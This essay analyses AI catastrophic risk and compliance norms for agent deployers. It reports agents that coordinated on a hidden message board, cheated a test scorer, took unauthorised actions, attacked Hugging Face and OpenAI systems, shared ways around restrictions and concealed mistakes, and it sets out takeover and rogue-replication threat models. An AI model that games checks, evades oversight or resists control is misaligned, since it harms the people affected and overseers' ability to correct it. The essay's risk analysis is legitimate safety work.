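More energy, more materials and fewer rivals would help an AI agent pursue almost any open-ended goal. In acquiring those resources, it would take what people need to live, much as clearing a construction site destroys the crabgrass. It would also have reason to copy itself. Instead of employing human scientists, a superintelligence could keep building computing clusters to run more instances of itself.

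What makes all this final is that nobody gets a second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, and this failure would leave no engineers. MIRI adds that tests on weaker or confined systems reveal little, because an AI can behave well until it has a real chance to take over. It could also prepare many routes to control at once, of which only one has to work. That puts the compliance formula inside a single agent. With k independent routes that each succeed with probability q,

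p = 1 − (1 − q)^k

so twenty routes at 5 percent each give 64 percent. In practice a failed attempt would warn people about the other routes, which is why it matters to the argument that a superintelligence would stay hidden until it could strike decisively.

If every premise is true, p is close to 1 for a superintelligence, and Hirshleifer's island is the right model. If the five premises are independent, someone who gives each a 90 percent chance should put the chance that all of them are true at 59 percent, while someone who gives each an even chance should put it at 3 percent. This partly explains why informed people can disagree so much. Even a p of 3 percent would be too high to allow one defector under a limit of 1 percent a year, assuming the catastrophe came within a year.

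Only part of the argument is about maximizing:

| Premise | What it concerns | What a restraint norm could change |
|---|---|---|
| AI outclasses human defenses | Capability | Nothing |
| It pursues its goal past every obstacle | Goals | Whether it has a point at which to stop |
| The goal is not what people intended | Training | Nothing |
| More resources always help | Maximizing goals | The goal and its limits |
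| It copies itself and takes resources | Capability, with a maximizing goal as the reason | Permissions and budget |
| There is no second try | Capability | Nothing |

The essay overstates how strongly persistence implies maximizing. Stockfish is extremely persistent, but it stops at checkmate. A superintelligence whose goal was only to increase tea orders by 5 percent, and which was content to be fairly sure of succeeding, would have no use for a second data center.

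MIRI would answer that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want a modest goal. According to the essay, developers are "extremely far" from being able to make wishes with a superintelligence at all, even badly worded ones. A restraint norm governs what deployers ask for, so if the agent's real goal is something else, the tea shop's modest target protects nobody, and compliant deployers are as dangerous as defectors. MIRI therefore wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence and does not propose rules about the goals people give it. A restraint norm is worth having only if agents mostly pursue the goals their deployers set. That seems roughly true of many current agents, with exceptions that became very visible in 2026.

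### Hanson's doubts and Nielsen's different worry

In his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, although many people in technology were saying so. In an addition to the post, Anders Sandberg, who had plotted a historical index of weapon lethality, reports that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

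Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". More government saves the world in some extreme, unlikely stories and ruins it in others, and nobody has a good way to weigh these stories against each other.

The lack of a trend is a fair objection to the claim that the world has been getting steadily more vulnerable. It is a weaker guide to the future risk from AI agents, which might remove the need for a large human support team, since one person could start ten thousand agents to do that team's work. Hacking is on Hanson's list, and the events of July 2026 are directly relevant to it, although a single episode doesn't establish a trend.

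The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks both sides of the debate over AI risk spend too much time on AI that escapes control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger lies in the power superintelligence gives to whoever uses it. In his main scenario, a member of a doomsday cult asks an obedient system for a virus that would kill most of humanity. A real doomsday cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, ran chemical and biological weapons programs, and killed dozens of people in its attacks. Lack of skill limited the damage, and AI could supply that skill. Developers can train their systems to refuse such requests, but others can undo that training cheaply. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which removing the safeguards from an openly available model cost a few hundred dollars.

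This is an awkward case for a restraint norm, because the cultist may be complying with it. The task is limited, the budget can be small, and the agent stops when it hands over the design. Compliant deployers therefore carry some risk as well. Call it q per deployer, and the yearly risk becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p)^D (1 − q)^(N − D)

With a million deployers and a q of one in ten million, perfect compliance with a norm about goals still leaves a yearly risk of about 9.5 percent. Only rules about what agents may help with, or what they are able to do, can lower that remaining risk.

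All of this assumes that a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a cheap and simple way to destroy humanity, exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite assumption the Friendly World Hypothesis, and suggests that much of the disagreement about AI depends on which of the two people assume. Not knowing of any such recipe is weak evidence that none exists. Nielsen describes a planet with carbon dioxide air and magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and chemists would find the idea far-fetched until they understood enough to start a fire, which could then burn across the planet.

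The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that people will meet smaller problems along the way and fix them, as they did with the ozone hole. Nielsen expects this to work in the short term but doubts it will later, if abilities jump faster than institutions can adapt. The record of 2026 provides some evidence on whether the smaller problems arrive first and whether anyone notices them in time.

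### The message board that drew in 1,200 agents

In late August 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent at OpenAI had set up a secret message board where about 1,200 agents gathered. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a "sprawling hierarchy" with a boss that assigned jobs. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) cited analysts who thought the agents' coordination significantly raised the risk of AI escaping human control.

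The figure of 1,200 comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Because there was so much material, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. The count of 1,200 is therefore rough, though it is based on the messages themselves.

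On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a very hard test of hacking ability, and meant each to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible, and an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help in a storage system that the others could reach. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part, and roughly 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

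OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and it ran with fewer safeguards than public models have.

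OpenAI had started the other 1,199 agents. The agent that started the board only recruited them, so this is no evidence that an agent can copy itself. Stopping that agent would probably have delayed things by hours. METR found that another agent had set up a less popular board about five hours earlier. Agents in training had also been leaving each other notes since May, and when OpenAI rebuilt the storage system in early July and wiped those notes, a new board appeared the day the rebuild was finished.

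"Boss" is also an exaggeration. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the founder passed its work to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. That successor did organize a good deal. When active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents METR sampled at random had at some point taken on work that traced back to it. But the rest of the activity had other origins, and some agents ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

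Every agent had a limited goal, which is the most uncomfortable detail for a restraint norm. Having one task with one correct answer is much closer to the tea shop's 5 percent target than to raising sales without end. But the agents had no way to stop without succeeding. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the right answer because they had worked out how to generate it by cheating. They kept going for days because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's scorer did not check this. They behaved like a tea shop agent told to make as sure as possible of reaching its 5 percent target.

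The budgets failed in a similar way. Each agent had a limit on its computing power, but the founder handed its work to a successor with more, and the board let hundreds of agents use their separate budgets on the same project. A norm that only caps each agent's use would not have limited the total. It would also have to forbid agents from handing over unfinished work and require them to report failure and stop.

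The episode also complicates the idea of a per-defector risk. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone, so adding up the risks of 1,200 isolated agents would have underestimated the total. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. They also cite experiments in which models refused about nine in ten harmful tasks when given the whole task, but at most one in six when it was split into harmless-looking pieces across separate sessions. Their results also show that no procedure can always predict whether an agent with unlimited memory and running time will do something dangerous. Such a procedure exists for agents with finite limits, but running it would usually take impossibly long.

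### Incidents outside the July attack

A separate group of agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki in much the same way. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) counted about 18,000 posts there in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The posts came from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on web research tasks. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026), which puts the number of edits at more than 15,000, reports that the activity lasted about two months. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were probably not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which would make the July board less unusual than it seemed.

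On September 16 OpenAI published six more cases. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists attempts to conceal mistakes, invent data and act without permission, all in training or testing. OpenAI also reported that a badly configured test environment had given its models access to the public internet during evaluations by outside laboratories. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers a further batch from October 16, which involved financial, medical and government data and brought the published total to 19. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose them.

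One of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

### How much the incidents reveal about p

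The incidents support some of MIRI's premises much better than others. To score well on tests, agents kept going when they hit obstacles, treated security measures as problems to solve, and took resources they had no permission to use. In several cases they wrote in their reasoning that an action was probably unauthorized, then took it anyway. The incidents give reason to doubt that AI systems will simply give up when a task proves impossible.

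The evidence suggests that AI agents are still far from being capable of causing a catastrophe. Agents broke into two well-resourced technology companies, and for eleven days nobody at OpenAI understood what was happening, even though one of its teams had noticed message board activity in late May. Once people understood, they stopped the runs and quarantined the model. Both companies survived, and the damage was repairable. These agents fit Bostrom's category of "moderately easy bombs".

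The absence of a catastrophe limits p less than the number of agents suggests. OpenAI started "tens of thousands" of agents in July. If there were 30,000, and each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would have been only 5 percent, so the true chance per agent is probably lower. But a deployer who starts one such agent every day at those odds runs a yearly risk of 3.6 percent, so even if the July runs were independent, they couldn't rule out a p of 1 percent. They weren't independent, however. Greenblatt attributes about 5 percent of the activity to another OpenAI model and most of the rest to the prototype, so the 30,000 runs may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent trials.

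We also can't take p from experts' published probabilities, because those describe the whole world. MIRI quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who once called a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number and later put the risk above 50 percent. A 10 percent chance over 20 years is about 0.5 percent a year. Divided evenly, that annual risk would be five in a million per deployer if there were 1,000 deployers, and five in a billion if there were a million.

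The events of 2026 should do little to change anyone's view of stronger agents, because they fit what people with opposite views expected. People who accept MIRI's argument expect weaker systems to do local damage and fail, since they lack the ability to do more. Those who trust people to fix problems as they arise also expect local damage, followed by repairs, and OpenAI did tighten its controls after July. The events do count against a p close to 1 for agents at the July level, and against the assumption that a limited task is enough to keep an agent within bounds.

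The figure will change. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The July agents ran inside one company, which could shut them all down, but if a million deployers had agents with the same abilities, nobody could switch them all off at once.

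## Which harms from AI agents add up instead?

Many harms from AI agents are each far too small to be a catastrophe, but they matter because a great many agents cause them. Unwanted traffic to websites is a modest example, but a useful one because several companies measure it.

### Bots that ignore robots.txt

The owner of a website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that bots should leave alone. An entry that closes a page to a bot is called a disallow line, and the bot can ignore it. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents for access to websites, calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Robots.txt is a voluntary restraint norm for machines, and there is already a record of whether bots comply with it.

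TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses web content, publishes figures on that record. Its latest figures, for the first half of 2026, cover page fetchers, the bots that load a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* (2026), about 15 percent of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that the owners had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the sites that had named them.

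Earlier figures can't be compared directly with this one, because they count requests instead of bots. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put violations at 13 percent of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reports that they reached 30 percent in the fourth. A few busy bots can account for most violations while most bots obey the rule, so the drop from 30 to 15 percent isn't evidence of progress. PPC Land (2026) notes that a bot can't violate a robots.txt file that doesn't name it. Only 9 percent of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, against 26 percent in North America, so a clean record may just mean that few site owners have heard of the bot.

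The operators also disagree about what the norm covers. Anthropic says all its bots obey robots.txt. OpenAI says the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page, and Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a violation regardless of the operator's policy, so some of the violations it counts come from companies that don't think the norm covers those requests.

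For the site's owner the arithmetic is simple. If bot i makes a share s_i of the unwanted requests, and x_i is 1 when it obeys and 0 when it doesn't, the remaining load is

L = Σ s_i(1 − x_i)

as a fraction of the original. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) gives shares for November 2026. GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, made 6.8 percent of AI bots' requests worldwide, and OAI-SearchBot, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's search answers, made 5.3 percent. From the other figures in the report, ChatGPT-User's share works out at about 1 percent.

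Suppose the tea shop's website gets 100,000 requests a month from AI bots in these proportions, and its owner wants none of them. If GPTBot obeys, 6,800 requests disappear. OAI-SearchBot's compliance removes another 5,300, and ChatGPT-User's about 1,000. Each reduction is the same size whether or not the other operators comply, provided that people don't switch from an assistant that complies to one that doesn't.

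A compliance rate for this kind of harm should therefore count traffic rather than operators. By that measure, ChatGPT-User, which reached disallowed pages on more sites than any other bot TollBit tracked, matters less than its reputation suggests. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) attributes 23.8 percent of AI crawlers' requests to Googlebot and 12.3 percent to all the crawlers outside the top nine. A single decision by Google could therefore affect about twice as many requests as full compliance by all those smaller crawlers.

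Even if the compliance rate stays the same, the number of violations can rise as agent traffic grows. Fortune (2026) cites the security firm HUMAN, which found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 percent in a year. A site that had 1,000 such visits a day and saw the same growth would now have about 79,500. If compliance prevented 90 percent of those visits, the site would still get nearly eight times as many as before.

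Every bot's requests add to the load on a server, but the damage may not grow in proportion to the load. Suppose the tea shop's server can handle 60 requests a second. Customers send 10 and bots send 100, so the site is down. If bots responsible for 40 percent of the bot traffic start to obey, the total falls to 70, the site stays down, and the owner has gained nothing. At 60 percent, the total falls to 50 and the site works again.

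### From small disruptions to collapse

Some people think whole societies could fail the way the tea shop's server does. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and the usual example is a superintelligence with the wrong goal. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulative risk is close to Bostrom's Type-2b, but Kasirzadeh emphasizes how the harms interact.

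In the decisive case, a single system extends into every important part of society. The more computing power it has, the better it becomes at getting more, and nothing limits this growth the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators.

The accumulative path begins with several AI systems causing local trouble, such as fake videos in politics, hacked household devices and job losses in some industries. At first, each disruption spreads only through the institutions connected to it. Then the disruptions start to reinforce one another. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to rally when the economy turns bad. Society gets worse at correcting itself, and each new disruption is more likely to worsen the earlier ones than to prompt a repair. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed is enough to make it collapse.

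Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has polluted public debate, surveillance is everywhere and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and years of disinformation make it almost impossible for governments to calm people or cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

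One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilizations were much less connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic. The paper describes a plausible mechanism for its accumulative path, but it doesn't model when recovery becomes impossible or estimate how likely the path is.

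The story also ends with something close to a decisive event. Somebody coordinates an attack on power grids across three continents, and the accumulated damage makes that attack fatal. Kasirzadeh's comparison with the build-up of nuclear weapons is mixed in the same way, because each extra warhead does no harm in its silo and mainly makes a single terrible event more likely or worse. Greenhouse gases, the paper's other comparison, are a clearer case of accumulation.

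### Forty percent, then sixty

In a threshold risk, the level of defection at which harm turns severe can arise from nothing more than steady damage and steady repair. Suppose there are 1,000 deployers, and each defector does one unit of damage a year to something society depends on, such as people's ability to trust documents. Every year people repair a fraction r of the damage outstanding. With D defectors, the damage after t years is

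S = (D/r)(1 − (1 − r)^t)

which climbs toward a ceiling of D/r, where repairs just keep up. Let r be 10 percent, and suppose that trust collapses at 5,000 units. (These numbers are as invented as the earlier values of p.)

If nobody complies, the ceiling is 10,000 and the collapse comes in about seven years. At 40 percent compliance, the ceiling is 6,000 and the collapse still comes, after about 17 years. At 60 percent, the ceiling is 4,000 and the collapse never comes. Getting below 500 defectors therefore prevents the collapse for good, as long as the other numbers don't change, whereas with the risk of a lone agent, fewer defectors only lengthen the expected wait.

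Kasirzadeh expects society's capacity for self-correction to shrink as damage mounts, which would lower r in this model. If r drops to 5 percent, only 250 defectors are tolerable and the norm needs 75 percent compliance instead of 50. If society waits until the damage is obvious, a compliance rate that would have been enough ten years earlier may no longer be enough.

In practice nobody would know the tipping point exactly. Suppose the best guess is that 50 percent compliance is just enough, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. For each compliance rate, the table shows the chance that the rate is too low, the harm if it simply adds up, and the lone-agent risk for 1,000 deployers when p is 1 percent.

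| Compliance | Additive harm left | Chance of eventually passing the tipping point | Yearly risk when one agent is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 2% | 98.2% |
| 90% | 10% | almost 0 | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | almost 0 | 9.6% |

As compliance rises from 40 to 60 percent, the threshold risk falls by 96 percentage points and the lone-agent risk by less than two. Above 90 percent compliance, nearly all the remaining reduction is in the lone-agent risk. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the lone-agent risk would stay at 100 percent until the last defector complied.

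The shape of the threshold column depends on how much people know. If they thought the tipping point was equally likely to be at any level of compliance, the chance of passing it would be 60 percent at 40 percent compliance and 10 percent at 90 percent compliance. These figures are the same as those for additive harm, so a threshold in an unknown place gives people the same incentives, and each extra complier reduces the expected harm by about as much as the last.

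If the tipping point is fairly well known, a campaign for a restraint norm that has won over 40 percent of deployers will have achieved almost nothing except some delay, and its supporters may give up just before further compliance would make a large difference. The campaign would also be wrong to spend heavily on persuading the last few holdouts.

### Institutions that stop needing people

The most developed account of an accumulative catastrophe describes people losing influence over their own institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these systems need people in order to function, and so have to keep them fed, educated and fairly content, but AI could remove that need.

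About 60 percent of American economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and so does the spending that guides what firms produce. Firms would then increasingly supply whoever still had money, which might mean other automated firms.

States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state" funded by oil, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while asking little of everyone else. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines under full control would not. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the results would lose much less than it would today.

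Using one institution to rescue another may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people unable to afford land, energy or food in a very rich economy, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

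The argument makes a stronger case about incentives than about how much they matter. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its example doesn't show what happens when that need disappears.

A restraint norm would reduce this harm less than it might seem. The tea shop's bounded agent, which stops at 5 percent more orders, replaces the shop's marketing assistant just as a maximizing agent would. Suppose a bounded agent displaces 80 percent as much human work as a maximizing one. If every deployer switched from defection to full compliance, displacement would fall by only a fifth, and what remains may still be above the tipping point. Deployers would mainly reduce this harm by keeping people in jobs and decisions where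 institutions need them, which a limit on an agent's goal doesn't require.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described a more mechanical version, the "production web". Companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities hand their management to AI systems and find that they trade faster with other automated companies. Eventually these companies can supply one another with everything they need without human input. Each is trying, roughly, to produce as much as possible. By the time people realize that the web is using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, they can't switch it off because it is too well defended and they depend on it for their basic needs.

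Readers of the scenario objected that it assumes the failure it is supposed to explain. A firm whose AI managers served its owners would also automate and trade at full speed, but it would spend the proceeds on what the owners wanted, which presumably includes breathable air. Its AI chief executive could tell the board what was happening. Human firms also compete hard, and most of what they make ends up as things people want. If the automated firms behave otherwise, the objectors said, the cause is an ordinary failure to align them with their owners, not a separate problem of many agents.

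Critch answered that loyalty to owners comes in degrees and that competition weakens it. At first the AI executive checks its decisions with the board. The checks are slow and rivals have dropped theirs, so the board tells the executive to stop asking, and a perfectly obedient one does. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the checks, but they can't reach an agreement.

The disagreement is mainly about how much the checks slow a firm's growth. A firm that grows by 9 percent a year while its rivals grow by 10 takes about 76 years to shrink to half its former size relative to them, which leaves plenty of time for owners to notice and governments to act. If the checks hold its growth to 5 percent, this takes about 15 years. The objectors think that keeping human values in the loop slows growth very little. Critch agrees about the long run but expects firms that pursue only growth to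 pull ahead early, when it matters most. The objectors are right that the scenario requires some failure of control inside the firms, but a small failure repeated across thousands of them might be enough, and it would be hard to see in any one firm.

### Four harms sorted by structure

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers seven dimensions for comparing such harms. The two most relevant here are whether a harm comes from a single agent or from several interacting, and whether its causal path is linear or non-linear. Chin uses "linear" for a chain of causes without feedback loops or cascades, not for harm that grows in proportion to the number of agents. Biological weapons and carbon emissions both count as linear, although a single release of a biological weapon could be catastrophic and one data center's emissions are not.

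Chin classes cyberattacks as single-agent and linear, and gradual loss of control as multi-agent and non-linear. Chin has no separate entry for self-copying or market manipulation. Self-copying resembles sudden loss of control, which Chin classes as single-agent and linear. Market manipulation's place in the table below is based on how trading agents interact.

| Harm | Main structure | Lone-agent route | Accumulative route |
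|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-copying agent | Single, linear | One agent makes copies faster than people remove them | Many small outbreaks exhaust the people who remove them |
| Mass cyber-intrusion | Single, linear | One attack disables something essential, such as a power grid | Thousands of break-ins add up, or weaken trust in networks |
| Market manipulation | Multiple, non-linear | One deployer trades under many false identities | Trading agents react to one another until prices collapse |
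| Loss of human influence | Multiple, non-linear | One superintelligence takes control | Deployers replace people one job at a time |

The self-copying agent comes closest to a case where one defector is enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the term rogue replication for an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, so that its copies persist after the task ends. The study recommends caps on spending, resources and the number of copies, which are the limits that make an agent bounded. But even here, the harm depends on a threshold of one lasting copy per agent. If each agent makes an average of 0.9 lasting copies before somebody removes it, an outbreak that starts with one agent produces about ten agents in all and dies out. At an average of 1.1, it can grow without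 limit. Deployers' compliance reduces the number of outbreaks roughly in proportion, but whether an outbreak stays small depends on how vigilant the companies that rent out computers are.

Harm from cyber-intrusion is currently mostly additive, since each break-in has its own victims and repair costs, and stopping half of the attackers would prevent roughly half of the damage. A single agent could still cause widespread harm by attacking targets on which everything else depends. Chin's "single-agent" label fits that case but is a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents carried out together.

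For markets, Chin describes the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, in which American share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, after losing almost $1 trillion in value. The trigger was a single large order to sell, and high-speed trading programs then sold in response to it and to one another. Asking whether one actor or many caused the crash is not very useful. The same order in a market with few such programs would probably have moved prices a little, and the same programs had traded on other days without a crash. (Chin uses the episode as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the programs had taken years to spread and did their damage in minutes.)

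One deployer can also manipulate deliberately by pretending to be a crowd. Reid and colleagues cite research that traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents each. A compliance rate that counts accounts would be badly wrong there, because one person with 1,000 accounts would make their own defection or compliance look widespread.

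Loss of human influence is the clearest case of a harm that adds up across agents, but a single agent could also cause it gradually, without a sudden takeover. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable agents get better deals, earn more money and buy more computing power, which makes them more capable still. If such a loop has no natural end, it could start with thousands of agents and leave one of them, or one deployer, in control. A limit on each agent's resources would interrupt the loop early, before any single agent looks dangerous.

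When a harm can either build up across many agents or come from a single violation, the compliance rate has to be high enough for the more demanding case. For cyber-intrusion, 60 percent compliance might keep ordinary losses bearable but be far too low to protect the power grid. Kasirzadeh similarly concludes that governments would need both central control of the most advanced systems and separate bodies to watch for damage building up in each sector.

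The routes can also reinforce each other, as they do in the 2040 story. If widespread defection makes society more fragile, an agent that would have failed in a healthy society may succeed in a weakened one, so p rises with the number of defectors. If p rises in proportion, and 1,000 defectors put it at one in 100,000, the yearly risk is about 1 percent. With 500 defectors, p is one in 200,000 and the yearly risk is about 0.25 percent. Halving the number of defectors cuts the risk by three-quarters, and 90 percent compliance would cut it by 99 percent.

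## Can defensive AI make a defector harmless?

A well-defended society should make each defector less dangerous. Defense against AI agents might be best-shot, as in Hirshleifer's missile example, where any one battery can save the whole city by hitting the incoming missile. One company with a good enough defensive system, or a large number of well-behaved agents keeping watch, could protect everybody, including people who contributed nothing. The world could then tolerate some defectors, because their agents would usually fail.

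Suppose a defense stops a share d of the attempts that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Each defector's risk falls from p to p(1 − d), and the yearly risk becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^D

With p at 1 percent and independent failures, this gives:

| Share of attempts stopped | 1,000 defectors | 100 defectors | 10 defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost 100% | 63% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |
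| 90% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Against 100 defectors, a defense that stops 99 percent of attempts lowers the risk from 63 percent to about 1 percent, which is as good as persuading 99 of them to comply. When the risk is small, it is approximately pN(1 − c)(1 − d), so defense and compliance can substitute for each other. With 1,000 deployers, 99.9 percent compliance and no defense would keep the risk to about 1 percent a year. So would 90 percent compliance and a defense that stops 99 percent of attempts, or no compliance and a defense that stops 99.9 percent.

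These figures treat d as the share of defectors that the defense stops over a whole year. Blocking 99 percent of attempts is much weaker than stopping 99 percent of defectors, because a defector can try repeatedly. An agent that makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of getting through, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first blocked attempt gets the agent found and shut down, its chance stays at 1 percent.

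For a similar reason, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, ranks detection above prevention in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). An attacker needs to get past refusals only once but has to evade detection every time. Detection has to be quick, though, because shutting down one agent achieves little if it has already passed on its method, as agents did on the German programming wiki.

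### Barak's argument from relative power

Barak also argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want. Barak's example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs. Two hundred years ago, a country with those weapons might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do "depends on its relative power, not its absolute power".

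In this argument, intelligence is roughly proportional to computing power, which people can use for attack, defense or neutral business. Police, armies and safety agencies now have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI multiplies what both sides can do with their resources, so if defenders keep their lead in computing power, the present balance should survive. The multiplier may be larger for attackers, but Barak doesn't think it can be infinite. Damage also becomes harder to increase as it grows, so killing the last tenth of humanity would take far more effort than killing the first tenth.

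This claim differs from the best-shot hope because it depends on the defenders' combined strength relative to the attackers'. It also depends on there being many superintelligences. Barak writes that if there were only one and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed". The disagreement with MIRI is therefore partly about whether the first superintelligence would have rivals by the time it could act.

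North Korea is a less comforting example than it seems, because its leaders want to stay alive and they respond to threats. An agent that expects to be switched off soon has less to lose. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether defensive AI could stop a takeover, such an agent might gamble on a small chance of success instead of waiting for a better one. That would make attacks more frequent, but the early ones would come from weaker agents and give defenders some practice.

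Barak gives no numbers, but a required compliance rate follows from the argument once somebody supplies them. Let c be the share of the world's computing power that compliant deployers control, and s the fraction of it that they spend on defense. In the worst case, defectors put all of theirs into attacks. If it takes k units of defense to stop one unit of attack, defenders hold as long as sc ≥ k(1 − c), or

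c ≥ k / (k + s)

| Defense needed per unit of attack (k) | Compliance needed if 5% goes to defense | Compliance needed if 20% goes to defense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 95% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 98% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.8% |

This argument requires compliant agents to defend against attacks as well as refrain from them. A tea shop that gives its agent a modest sales target keeps it from attacking but doesn't make it defend anyone. The worst case is also too pessimistic, since most defectors' agents would be trying to make money. If only a hundredth of their computing power were used dangerously, and 5 percent of compliant computing power went to defense, 95 percent compliance would be enough even at a k of 100.

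Readers who disagreed with Barak mostly thought k could be very large. One critic gave the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. The critic guessed that 50 experts might be able to create them, while more than 5,000 might be unable to stop them from killing 30 percent of humanity. Barak, also relying on intuition, thought 5,000 experts would have a good chance against 50, but admitted knowing little about mirror bacteria. Another reader doubted that anyone could build them.

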